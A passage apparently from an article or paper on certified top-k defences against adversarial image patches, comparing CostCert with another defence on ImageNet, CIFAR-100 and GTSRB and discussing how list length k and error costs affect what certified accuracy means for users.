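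| ImageNet, 3% | 64.0% | 59.0% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, 2.4% | 68.4% | 69.2% | impossible |
| GTSRB, 2.4% | 66.8% | 60.0% | 90% |

A customer comparing groceries might choose correctly 94% of the time, but someone trying to tell a genuine handbag from four good copies probably would not. The traffic-sign comparison is less exact than the others because the two defences used different networks. If the only alternative is CostCert's own first label, the person choosing needs to be right only 62% of the time for ImageNet with 2% patches and 45% of the time for GTSRB.

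This calculation gives all mistakes equal weight. A shopper who taps on the wrong carton of milk loses a few seconds, while someone who takes the wrong herb may be poisoned. When a wrong choice can cause serious harm, even a high $s$ may not be enough, and the system needs to limit which labels can appear.

The list must also be short compared with the number of labels that would be plausible without it. Five labels out of GTSRB's 43 narrow the choice considerably. But if a sign's shape and colours already show that it is one of the eight speed limits, a random list of five of them would include the right one 62.5% of the time.

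Developers should choose k before they see the accuracy figures, preferably based on how many results users look at. Certified accuracy never falls as k grows, so they could otherwise reach any target by lengthening the list. If an app shows three matches before the user has to scroll, the relevant figure for 2% patches on ImageNet is CostCert's 59.4% at k = 3, even if the system returns five.
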